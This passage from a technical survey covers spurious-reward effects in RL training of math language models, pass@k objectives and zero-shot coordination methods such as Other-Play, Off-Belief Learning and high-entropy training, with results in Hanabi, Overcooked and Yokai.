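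The untrained model's score was also misleadingly low. Putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4% without any training, according to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later note from the same project as the original study. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain from training came from the model adapting to the prompt's format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers with official or standardised results, and argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples. In the revised version of their study, Shao and colleagues say that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect a real improvement in ability.

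Leaked test problems cannot explain all the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to train two saved versions of OLMo-2 on newly generated problems. One version came from the end of general pretraining and the other from slightly later, after training on more specialised material had begun. When both were trained on the same answers written by the later version, with the same random rewards, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. Because the training signal was identical, the difference must come from what each version had already learned.

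In another experiment, they replaced the mathematics questions with random strings. When they kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Apparently, even nonsense problems could elicit a useful way of working, which rewards then reinforced by chance.

The best runs give an exaggerated impression of the typical gain. When the later version learned from the earlier version's answers, its best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. A designer could train many copies and keep the best, but finding the best copy requires a test with known answers, and the designer could have used those answers as rewards in the first place.

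### Rewarding any success in several attempts

A designer can also keep the true reward but change how many attempts it covers. Suppose the original objective is the chance that a single attempt is correct, called pass@1. The designer might instead train on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is

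1 − (1 − p)^k,

and a small increase in p raises this by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. For k = 8, the multiplier is about 5.6 at p = 0.05 and 0.06 at p = 0.5. For pass@1, it is always 1. Training on pass@8 therefore puts most of its weight on problems the model rarely solves and nearly ignores those it solves half the time.

On a single problem, both objectives are highest when p = 1. They come apart when the model has to choose between methods without knowing which one suits the problem. In an invented example, method A solves 60% of problems and method B solves 80%. Both methods solve 40% of the problems, and every problem yields to at least one of them. If the model uses B with probability q, then

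pass@1 = 0.6 + 0.2q

pass@2 = 0.4 + 0.2(1 − q²) + 0.4[1 − (1 − q)²].

Pass@1 is highest at q = 1, where the model always uses B and solves 80% of problems. Pass@2 is highest at q = 2/3, because two attempts are more useful when they sometimes differ. A model trained to the end on pass@2, the altered objective, would solve 73% of problems on the first attempt, 7 points less than at q = 1.

But if the model starts with a strong habit of using A, with q = 0.1, pass@2 initially rises 3.4 times as steeply with q as pass@1 does, or 1.7 times as steeply per attempt. Some initial training on pass@2 can break the habit sooner, and switching to pass@1 can then take the model the rest of the way to 80%. As with the altered reward in Shang and colleagues' model, the initial training on pass@2 only saves time.

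## Training against relabelled partners: Other-Play

Agents that share every reward have no reason to exploit each other, but they can still fail to coordinate if they have learned different conventions. Other-Play addresses this by training an agent with a copy of itself that may use different names for some actions or observations.

### Why self-play produces arbitrary conventions

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small game. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the number in the matching cell of a payoff table.

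| | Partner: first | Partner: second | Partner: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner: first** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Learner: second** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Learner: third** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The players get the highest possible score, 2, only if both always choose the first action or both always choose the second. Training that maximises the self-play return must end at one of these conventions, and which one is random because the game favours neither.

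A small chance shift early in training can be enough to push a policy toward the first action. Suppose the policy chooses the three actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Against a copy of itself, the first action earns 2(p₁ − p₂) + p₃ on average, while the third always earns 1. The first action is therefore better than the third once p₁ is more than three times p₂. A policy past this ratio gains by choosing the first action more often. Its partner, being a copy, does the same, which makes the first action better still.

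Two agents with the same convention earn 2, and two with opposite conventions earn −2, so a large population split evenly between the conventions averages 0. An agent that always chooses the third action earns 1 with everyone. Choosing that action instead of following a convention lowers the training score from 2 to 1 but eliminates the gap of 2 between training and test scores, so Δ is 1.

Larger tasks allow many more conventions. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four agents to move from the centre of a grid to four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Ordinary self-play agents scored an average of 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other training runs.

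### The Other-Play objective

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. The method starts from the symmetries of a game, which are the relabellings of its states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. The three-action game has two symmetries, one that changes nothing and one that swaps the first and second actions for both players. Swapping the first and third actions would change the payoffs, so it is not a symmetry.

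Let Φ be the set of symmetries, and let φ(π²) be the second player's policy after relabelling φ. The Other-Play objective is

J_OP(π) = average over φ in Φ of J(π¹, φ(π²)).

In the three-action game, this is the average of two scores, one with an ordinary copy as partner and one with a copy whose first two actions are swapped.

| Both players always choose | With an ordinary copy | With a relabelled copy | J_OP |
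|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Second action | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Third action | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mixing the actions doesn't help. If both players use the same policy and choose the third action with probability s, J_OP is 1 − (1 − s)², which is highest at s = 1.

Hu and colleagues justify the objective by imagining two designers who agree on a training method but have no shared names for the actions. Over many runs, the method therefore produces each convention and its mirror image equally often. Hu and colleagues proved that J_OP equals the average score of such a mixture of policies when it plays itself, so maximising J_OP should give the designers the best achievable score. The proof assumes that all policies that maximise J_OP are compatible, which is false in some games.

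A second example shows how much the score can depend on the partner's training. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, and two trained separately match one time in nine, so they average 0.11 together. Other-Play agents settle on the tenth lever because it is the only one that stands out. In an experiment with 30 seeds, they scored 0.9 both in training and when paired with separately trained Other-Play agents.

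But a self-play agent never pulls the tenth lever, so an Other-Play agent paired with one earns nothing. Unlike the third action in the three-action game, which is safe with any partner, the tenth lever is only good with partners who also avoid arbitrary choices. A learner that practised with a wide variety of self-play agents would not learn to pull the tenth lever either. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that the best reply to such a population is to pull one of the other nine.

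### Hanabi, with programs and with people

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to play cards of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25, and lose the game if they make three mistakes. Players have a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. Self-play agents turn these hints into private codes. One pair may use "blue" to mean "play your newest card", while another may use "red".

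Renaming the colours leaves Hanabi unchanged, so its known symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging five colours. Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to an existing self-play method, with and without an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether its cards are playable. They trained twelve agents for each combination, using three seeds for each of four network designs.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
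|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play + prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play + prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play raised the cross-play score by 12.8 points without the prediction task and by 4.4 with it, while lowering the self-play score by less than 0.1 points. The prediction task also adds to the training objective, and it raised the cross-play score more on its own than Other-Play did. Hu and colleagues think the prediction task encourages agents to act on what they actually know about the cards.

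Rearranging colours removes only codes that treat some colours differently from others. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Rearranging the colours does not change this code, but it still fails with a partner that has not learned it.

The researchers also recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a self-play bot. The researchers used each deck twice, once with each bot, and with a different person each time.

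The pairs averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot, losing all their lives in 45% of games, and 9.15 points with the self-play bot, losing all their lives in 85%. Pairs with the Other-Play bot scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three. These averages include points from games that ended on a third mistake. Under the usual rule such games score zero, and pairs with the self-play bot would have averaged much less. The evidence is encouraging but thin, because each bot played only 20 games. The self-play bot was also downloaded from an earlier project, so the bots may have differed in more than their training objective.

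### Off-Belief Learning

The following year, much of the same team tried to remove every kind of private code, including those that colour-swapping leaves in place. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes what a hint reveals under the rules from what it suggests by convention. For example, a hint that a card is green establishes its colour, but concluding that the card is also worth playing requires an inference about the partner's habits.

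Off-Belief Learning trains a policy π₁ on a deliberately false assumption about the past. At each move, the learner assumes that everyone's earlier moves came from some fixed policy π₀, but that everyone will follow π₁ from now on. It values an action a after a history h at

Q(h, a) = average return from taking a and then following π₁, over the hidden situations that π₀ would make likely given h.

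If π₀ acts at random, a partner's past moves carry no information beyond what the rules reveal, so the learner has no conventions to interpret. It can still choose hints that give its partner useful information, because it expects the partner to act sensibly on them.

The meaning of past moves no longer depends on what the learner is currently doing, so its best choices can be worked out backwards from the end of the game. Hu and colleagues proved that for a given π₀ and amount of randomness in choosing actions, every run should reach the same policy.

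They illustrated this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a lamp, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. Self-play agents invent a lamp code, which scores 10 with partners that share it and −10 with partners that use the opposite code. Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning give up the 5 points to show Bob the animal, so they score 5 with either kind of partner.

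The proof requires players to take turns. In a single round of simultaneous choices, the method is the same as self-play and can settle on either convention. Designers can avoid this by treating one player as moving second without seeing the first move. In the three-action game, the second player would then assume a random first move, value its actions at 1/3, 1/3 and 1, and choose the third, and the pair would earn 1. This equals the Other-Play score without requiring knowledge of the symmetries, but the designers have to agree on which player counts as second.

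Training can also continue in levels, with each finished policy used as π₀ for the next level. The level-2 learner interprets its partner's moves as those of a sensible level-1 player, which brings conventions back in a predictable way. The table shows average Hanabi scores over five training runs. Early in its training, Colour Bot received extra reward for hinting colours. Clone Bot learned to imitate human games.

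| Learner | Self-play | Cross-play | With Colour Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Other-Play agents score high in cross-play, but not with partners that follow other conventions. In Hanabi, they consistently learned to use number hints to tell a partner to play a card, so they could interpret each other's hints but not Colour Bot's. Compared with Other-Play, the level-1 policy scores about 3 points lower in self-play and 5 points higher with the policy that imitates human play.

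### Imitations of human players

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built stronger stand-ins for human partners. They trained networks to imitate players in more than 100,000 two-player games from the website hanab.live, then improved them by self-play with a penalty for drifting from the human style. These human proxies scored an average of 22.76 when playing with copies of themselves. Their first choice of move matched the person's 63% of the time on human games not used in training. The researchers keep the proxies on a server and allow each entrant 1,000 games, so that nobody can train against them.

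| Training | Two players: mean | Two players: median | Three players: mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | – |

Off-Belief Learning used no human data, yet in the two-player game it beat every entrant trained on the small set of human games released for the challenge. Other-Play scored higher than self-play by 3.75 points with two players and 6.53 with three. Other-Play's two-player median is about 5 points above its mean, which suggests that many games went fairly well while others ended in a third mistake and a score of zero.

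These differences are imperfect measurements of Δ. The self-play entry came from a single training run, and the Off-Belief Learning entry was a ready-made agent with a different learning algorithm and network. Dizdarević and colleagues had no three-player version of that agent to test. The proxies also imitate a community with its own written conventions, which casual players may not know. The researchers left the comparison with live human partners to future work.

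### Learning the symmetries

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries. The list is obvious in Hanabi, but in general, finding it is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure (the graph isomorphism problem). Muglich and colleagues therefore had agents learn relabellings from experience. They also relaxed the definition, so that a relabelling only has to turn good self-play policies into other policies that score equally well, even if it doesn't preserve the rules of the game.

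In their Hanabi experiment, each agent first trained six self-play policies. It then searched for ways of renaming actions and observations that kept those policies' scores high, and selected the best eleven. Finally, it trained a new policy on the Other-Play objective, using these eleven relabellings instead of the 120 colour rearrangements.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
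| Other-Play, 120 known symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-Play, 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |

The learned relabellings can connect policies whose codes differ in more than their use of colours, so the learner has to work with a wider range of partners. The known symmetries helped much less here than in the 2020 experiments, which used a different learning algorithm, so the gain from Other-Play depends heavily on the algorithm designers add it to. The gain also depends on how well they tune ordinary self-play, because a large bonus for random play can make separately trained agents compatible without any relabelling.

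The result in the cooking game Overcooked V2 was far weaker. Learned relabellings raised the cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162.33 to 27.81. Δ is positive, yet the new agents perform poorly with any partner. Muglich and colleagues also warn that the method relies heavily on the self-play policies it uses to learn the relabellings.

### When several policies are best

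Other-Play can have more than one answer even when it is given a complete list of symmetries. Treutlein and colleagues showed this with a game that has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 otherwise. Between rounds, each player sees which lever the other pulled. The levers are interchangeable, and so are the players.

In the first round, the players can only choose at random, and they match half the time. If they fail to match, they have to choose at random again. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating the lever they pulled or both switching to the other one. Either policy earns 0.5 on average, the highest Other-Play score. A player who repeats and a partner who switches average −0.5, so a population split evenly between the two policies averages 0.

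In the experiments, Other-Play found both policies about equally often. Learned relabellings do not help, because no renaming of the levers turns "repeat" into "switch". A third lever would solve the problem, because only one lever would then stand out after each round. After a match, it would be the lever both players had pulled, and after a mismatch, the lever neither had pulled.

Treutlein and colleagues proposed a fix in which the designers agree on a tie-breaking function. In their experiments, this was a neural network with fixed random weights that assigns a number to each course of play. Each designer trains up to 32 policies and keeps the one with the highest average number. They proved that an ideal version of this rule is optimal, and the version they tested came close to the best possible score in two small games. They still consider it unsatisfactory, because designers who agree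 on an arbitrary function have already made the kind of arrangement that zero-shot coordination is supposed to rule out. They think a shared preference for simple behaviour, such as repeating what has just worked, is more reasonable.

Other researchers want agents to agree on a convention during play. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a game in which two agents must privately pick the same one of five cards. Each agent sees the cards in a different arrangement, so they can't rely on a convention like "the red one" or "the one on the left", but they can point at cards before choosing.

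### Separate implementations

Treutlein and colleagues also suggested a stricter test of zero-shot coordination, in which designers may share the general idea of a method but no seeds, settings or code. The Yokai experiment by Wolski and colleagues, published in August 2026, simulates this condition for Other-Play. Policies from different implementations averaged 4.85 points together (95% confidence interval 4.75 to 4.94), about the same as the 4.89 points for policies from the same implementation (4.61 to 5.17). The researchers left out half of the 176 policies, which came from implementations that averaged less than 5 points in self-play.

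This filter is reasonable because a designer can measure self-play before deployment and discard a version that plays badly. But in one of the implementations that passed, three of the eight seeds still produced noticeably weaker policies, so a designer who trained only once could easily get a weak one by chance.

Wolski and colleagues used only one underlying learning algorithm, and they leave open whether Off-Belief Learning would do as well. They also did not vary the list of symmetries. Two teams working from a written description could disagree about that list, for example about whether the players are interchangeable, and so train on different objectives. The study gives no cross-play scores for agents trained without Other-Play, so it measures how well the method works when the code changes, but not how much it improves cross-play in Yokai.

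## A large bonus for random play: Hanabi, Overcooked and Yokai

Other-Play needs a list of a game's symmetries, and agents that learn the list from experience get uneven results. In *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel and colleagues removed arbitrary conventions without a list. They kept ordinary self-play and raised the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly training rewards random action choices. This made separately trained agents almost perfectly compatible in two-player Hanabi but failed in Yokai, and some very small games show why it can fail.

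### The bonus and the update

The entropy of a policy in a given situation measures how evenly it spreads its choices. If the policy picks among n actions with probabilities p₁ to p_n, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_n ln p_n).

Entropy is 0 when the policy always picks the same action and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n actions are equally likely. With three actions, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, and equal probabilities give 1.10.

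Plain policy-gradient training moves the policy in the direction ∇J, which raises the self-play return J fastest. Entropy-regularised training moves it in the direction

∇J + α × (average over games of the sum of γᵗ∇H_t),

where H_t is the entropy of the agents' choices at step t, γ is the discount factor and α is the entropy coefficient. The second term pushes choices towards equal probabilities in every situation the agents meet, and pushes hardest in the situations they meet most often.

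### One policy from every starting point

Forkel and colleagues analysed a learner that keeps a separate score for every action after every history it could have seen. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. They proved that every finite cooperative game has a threshold for α. Above the threshold, a learner that exactly follows the regularised gradient reaches the same policy wherever it starts, and no symmetry of the game changes that policy. Separately trained agents are then identical, so their cross-play score equals their self-play score.

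The proof starts from the bonus alone, which pulls every policy towards uniformly random play. When α is very large, the game's rewards disturb this pull only slightly. They shift the resting point a little but do not create a second one. Relabelling the game turns any resting point into a resting point. Since there is only one, relabelling must leave it unchanged, so it is symmetric.

Once learning settles, the learner chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/α), where Q(a) is the average return from taking a if everyone then keeps playing the current, partly random policy. In the three-action game from the previous section, where matching on the first or second action earns 2 and the third action always earns 1, the threshold for α is about 1.1. With α = 1.2, the learner chooses the three actions with probabilities 0.28, 0.28 and 0.44. It has no convention, but it plays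 badly, averaging 0.69.

The remedy is greedification, in which the trained agent plays only its most probable action and breaks ties at random. In the three-action game, it always plays the third action and earns 1 with any partner. Greedification works because the most probable action has the highest Q, however probable the other actions remain. But that Q is for play with a partner who still acts partly at random, which matters in the next game.

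The first version of the theorem also covered learners that take finite steps and estimate the gradient from sampled games, as all practical learners do. Forkel and colleagues later found a mistake in that part of the proof and could not repair it. They still expect the claim to be true, but the theorem now covers only exact, continuous movement along the gradient. It does not cover neural networks either, so the evidence for the method in large games is experimental.

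### An update without an objective

One might assume that the regularised update climbs some combined measure of return and randomness. In general no such measure exists.

Suppose an agent makes two choices. A setting x controls the first, which leads to the second with probability p(x), and a setting y controls the second. The bonus moves x at the rate αH₁′(x) and y at the rate αp(x)H₂′(y), where α is the entropy coefficient and H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two choices. These rates are not the slopes of a single function, because then changing x would alter the rate for y exactly as much as changing y alters the rate for x. Here x affects the rate for y through p(x), but y does not affect the rate for x. In most games, therefore, no altered objective produces these updates, and a large entropy coefficient counts here as a changed update rule.

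The standard maximum-entropy objective is J plus α times the average total entropy over a game. The guarantee fails for this objective because its gradient contains an extra term that credits each action with the randomness it makes possible later.

Forkel and colleagues show this by adding a second round to the three-action game. Players reach it only if they earn 2 in the first round, and each then picks one of ten actions that are all worth nothing. Agents that play at random throughout collect an average total entropy of about 3.2. Agents that always match on the first action have no entropy in the first round but always reach the second, where they collect 4.6. A larger α therefore strengthens the incentive to settle on a convention. The regularised update avoids this problem because it never credits the first action with the second round's entropy.

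### The cat-and-dog game

Forkel and colleagues also tested the method on the lamp game from the Off-Belief Learning research. In the original game, Alice can signal to Bob with a lamp without losing points, or give up 5 points to show him the animal. In their version, she gives up 3 or 8 points to show him, and either player can quit for 1 point.

| Policy | Revealing costs 3 | Revealing costs 8 |
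|---|---|---|
| Lamp code, partner uses the same code | 10 | 10 |
| Lamp code, partner uses the opposite code | −10 | −10 |
| Alice reveals, Bob names the animal he sees | 7 | 2 |
| Alice bails out | 1 | 1 |

Revealing is the best policy that doesn't use a private code, under either penalty for revealing. When the penalty was 3, training with coefficients of 8.1, 8.3 and 8.5, followed by greedification, found this policy. With coefficients of 7.5 to 7.9, Alice still revealed, but Bob had learned an arbitrary meaning for the lamp, which Alice no longer used.

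When revealing cost 8, the method did not find the policy worth 2. By the formula for the resting point, at α = 8.1 Bob names the right animal only 71% of the time after seeing it, and otherwise bails out or names the wrong one. Revealing therefore brings in about 6.7 points on average, enough to cover a cost of 3 but not 8, so Alice learns to bail out. Greedification then makes Bob reliable, but too late to change what Alice learned. Lowering α does not help, because revealing at a cost of 8 beats bailing out only when α is below about 4, and by then the agents have settled on a lamp code.

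A second small game shows a different weakness. Two players each pick one of three actions and score only if they match. Matching on the first or second action earns 3 points, and matching on the third earns 2. High-entropy training gives the first two actions equal probability and the third a lower one, so the greedified players choose at random between the first two and average 1.5 points, whereas always choosing the third would earn 2. With the ten levers in the previous section, the method would likewise choose among the nine identical levers and ignore the one that stands out. Other-Play's objective favours the better policy in all three cases. A randomness bonus can stop agents from breaking a symmetry, but it does not lead them to use the symmetry to find an option that stands out.

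### Hanabi with two to five players

For their larger experiments, Forkel and colleagues used independent PPO, a common policy-gradient method in which each agent learns from its own observations. They tried coefficients from 0.01 to 0.10 in two-player Hanabi and found that 0.05 gave the best cross-play. They then trained new agents at 0.05 so that a lucky batch would not inflate the result. The table gives average scores after greedification, where the high coefficient is 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

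| Players | Self-play, 0.01 | Self-play, high | Cross-play, 0.01 | Cross-play, high | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 24.51 | 24.48 | 15.45 | 24.45 | 9.00 |
| Three | 24.76 | 24.48 | 3.57 | 24.28 | 20.71 |
| Four | 24.59 | 24.34 | 0.31 | 24.10 | 23.79 |
| Five | 24.09 | 23.32 | 0.32 | 21.27 | 20.95 |

With two players, the large bonus lowered the self-play score by 0.03 points, which is within the margin of error, and raised the cross-play score by 9. With more players, each player comes from a different training run, so a team has more conventions to reconcile. With a bonus of 0.01, such teams of four or five score almost nothing. Switching to a network that processes public and private information separately raised the five-player cross-play score from 21.27 to 23.59.

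With two players, the cross-play score is slightly higher than those of much more complex methods. The best earlier score was 24.30, and Forkel and colleagues matched it with their own version of Off-Belief Learning, trained to its sixth level. One run of that version took more than 240 hours, compared with more than 40 for independent PPO. With three players, their Off-Belief Learning agents scored 24.47, above the 24.28 in the table but below the 24.55 that independent PPO reached with the other network.

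The size of the improvement is much less certain than the high final score. In a separate experiment with the same coefficient of 0.01 and the same type of network, four runs averaged 22.78 in cross-play instead of 15.45. Measured against those runs, Δ for two players would be about 1.7. Each average comes from only four runs, and such small samples evidently vary a great deal at low coefficients.

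The results also depend on a setting called λ, which controls how much the learner relies on the rewards it later received rather than its own forecasts of them. With a coefficient of 0.05, cross-play was 24.48 at λ = 0.9 but only 16.18 at 0.8, although self-play stayed at 24.51. Forkel and colleagues suggest that errors in the forecasts can favour one convention over its mirror image. At λ = 1, which removes the forecasts' influence on later rewards, the agents were fully compatible but scored only 14.96 with any partner. A designer who copied the coefficient without checking λ could lose most of the benefit.

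### Overcooked and the value of varied practice

In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points for delivering soup. Forkel and colleagues trained 48 agents at each coefficient on the standard kitchens. As the coefficient rose, cross-play scores approached self-play scores, with or without greedification. At large coefficients, scores were much higher with greedification. In some kitchens, cross-play scores kept improving up to a coefficient of 0.50, fifty times the usual value, and occasionally self-play scores did too.

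The gain might have little to do with conventions. According to *OvercookedV2*, separately trained cooks often fail because a partner's slightly different timing or route puts them in positions they have never practised. The table shows the effect of starting self-play episodes from such positions in the three kitchens where ordinary agents had a large gap.

| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
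|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied practice nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination and more than halved it in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring, 71 points of the original 118-point gap remained, so something else must also contribute to it. In the two other standard kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already worked well with partners they hadn't trained with.

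A toy game from the same study isolates the effect of practice. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which lights one of two bulbs depending on the animal. Odd-numbered bulbs always mean one animal and even-numbered bulbs the other. Bob can therefore identify the animal from the bulb whichever button Alice presses, and they need no convention. Self-play agents still failed with partners they had not trained with, because each Bob had practised only with the few buttons his own Alice preferred. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

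A large entropy coefficient gives every agent a partner somewhat like that random Alice. It may therefore help in Overcooked by making agents practise in a wider range of situations, and in Hanabi by removing private codes, though both effects may contribute to some extent in each game. Forkel and colleagues' experiments do not separate these effects. One way to separate them would be to raise the coefficient for agents that already practise from varied starting positions and measure how much cross-play still improves.

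### Yokai and games that need commitment

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, turned a cooperative card game into a harder test of coordination. The players must gather face-down cards into groups of the same colour. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one card, and then either turns up a hint card or places one on the board. A hint can show several colours and can be false. Once a card has a hint on it, nobody can move it or look at it again.

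Players can also end the game early. If the cards are correctly grouped, each hint card still face down earns 5 points, each one face up but unplaced earns 2, and each correctly placed one earns 1. Teams therefore score highest by stopping as soon as possible, usually before any player has seen every card. If a player ends the game before the cards are correctly grouped, the whole team loses.

In this game, Forkel and colleagues closed the gap between self-play and cross-play only when they raised the entropy coefficient so far that the agents no longer learned to play effectively, even with greedification. Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning also kept a gap in Yokai, although both methods and high-entropy training had come close to perfect cross-play in Hanabi. The ranking of the methods also changed, so success in Hanabi is a poor guide to choosing a method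 for other games.

The penalty for revealing in the cat-and-dog game suggests an explanation. Ending a Yokai game early helps only if a partner's moves and hints are reliable, and a partner trained with a large bonus makes many moves at random. Caution is therefore the right response during training, but the agent stays cautious after greedification, when its partner no longer moves at random. The very large number of possible moves may make this worse, since random play seldom finds a useful one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A moderate bonus can still help in Yokai. When Wolski and colleagues trained Other-Play agents on the game, a coefficient of 0.05 worked better than 0.01 with every type of network they tried.

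*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, which shares two authors with Forkel and colleagues' paper, reports three more tests of high entropy. The first is the game in which two agents point at cards and then privately pick one of five. Cross-play never rose above chance, which is one match in five, even with entropy coefficients up to 100,000. Agents that were trained to attend to the same objects as their partner, and could see where the partner was attending, picked the same card as an unfamiliar partner 82% of the time. The pair must settle on one card during play, and removing every preference for a particular card does not give them a way to do that.

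In the second test, two agents had to collect apples together. A larger bonus improved both self-play and cross-play but did not fully close the gap between them. The third test used a kitchen from *OvercookedV2* in which only one cook knows the recipe. The best coefficient raised cross-play from 104.2 to 125.3, but with standard errors of 17.8 and 14.4, the increase could be due to chance. The researchers also chose that coefficient by its cross-play score and did not report new runs with it, so the reported score probably makes it look better than it is.

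### Strangers trained by the same recipe

A designer can choose the coefficient without any real strangers by training several agents and pairing them in cross-play, as Forkel and colleagues recommend. But agents that share a training recipe represent only a narrow range of possible strangers. The theorem guarantees compatibility only between learners with the same coefficient, the same way of representing a policy and the same game.

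In two-player Hanabi, agents trained with different coefficients were almost perfectly compatible if both coefficients were large and close together. Networks with no memory of earlier turns needed much larger coefficients to become compatible with each other than networks with memory did. Forkel and colleagues think this is because an agent that remembers only its latest observation has to convey more with each hint, which requires a more specialised code.

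These tests still pair agents trained by the same method. Wolski and colleagues distinguish them from inter-algorithm cross-play, which pairs agents trained by different methods, and their reassuring result about separate implementations does not cover that case. In Hanabi, Other-Play agents did well with each other but very badly with a bot that preferred colour hints. High-entropy agents could likewise settle on one way of playing that other partners do not follow. Testing them with such a bot, or with the human proxies described in the previous section, would measure this risk.

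A related method uses entropy to stabilise teams with no unfamiliar partners. In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that groups of language models often do badly because they switch between incompatible ways of dividing the work. Their method adds an entropy term whose weight can differ between agents and situations. They prove that the resulting game has a single equilibrium if the entropy term is strong enough to outweigh the agents' influence on each other's choices. Entropy here selects one equilibrium from several, whereas in single-agent learning it mainly encourages exploration.

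On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, the version of DICE that fine-tunes the models beat other fine-tuning methods by an average of 8.5 percentage points, and a version that only adjusts prompts beat comparable methods by 4.3. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the condition in their proof can be too strict for large language models, and they treat it mainly as a guide to design. The gains show that DICE helps a fixed team, but not whether it helps with unfamiliar partners.

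### The same objective with a different description of the game

Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, trained compatible Hanabi agents with the ordinary self-play objective. Most Hanabi agents receive the state of the game as a string of ones and zeros and choose from a fixed, numbered list of actions, in which a hint about red and the same hint about blue are unrelated entries. Sudhakar and colleagues instead described the game in English and wrote each action as a short phrase, such as "reveal blue 2". A small pretrained language model turns the description and the action into lists of numbers, and further layers combine these to estimate the return from that action in that situation.

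In this form, two situations that differ only in colour are described in almost the same words, so what the agent learns about one carries over to the other. In two-player games, the new agents scored about as well with separately trained copies as with themselves. Agents that had the text description but kept the old numbered list of actions did better in cross-play than ordinary agents but worse than agents with both changes, so both changes contributed. Pretraining made learning faster, though the language model also had to keep learning during play.

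The agents also played with partners trained by other methods, a broader test than cross-play between seeds. They played well with Off-Belief Learning agents. When paired with ordinary self-play agents, the least flexible partners in the study, they scored higher than Off-Belief Learning agents did. Sudhakar and colleagues conclude that their agents are more flexible than Off-Belief Learning agents, though they trained only three agents per method. A version trained on games with two, three, four and five players did even better with agents from other methods, probably because its training included more varied play.

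The result weakens the case that self-play fails in Hanabi because its objective is wrong, since part of the failure comes from a description of the game that hides its symmetries from the learner. However, changing the description did not remove the problem in teams of three to five players. Their cross-play scores fell below their self-play scores but stayed above 15 points, compared with cross-play scores of 21 to 24 for independent PPO with a large entropy coefficient. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different learning algorithms, and neither study tested the text description and the large bonus together.

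## Staying close to human play, and training with partners who have other goals

A driver entering a new country needs to know which side of the road people use there. Other-Play and a large entropy coefficient do not help, because both work by removing any preference between left and right. When people already share a convention, a designer can collect examples of their behaviour and train the learner to stay close to it. Without such examples, the designer can train the learner with partners that have different goals, hoping that some resemble the people it will meet.

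### Learning which side of the road to use

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, gave learners a few observations of their future partners. Each agent maximises

J(π) + λ Σ ln π(a | s),

where J is its self-play return, the sum runs over the observed pairs of a situation s and an action a, and λ is the weight on imitation.

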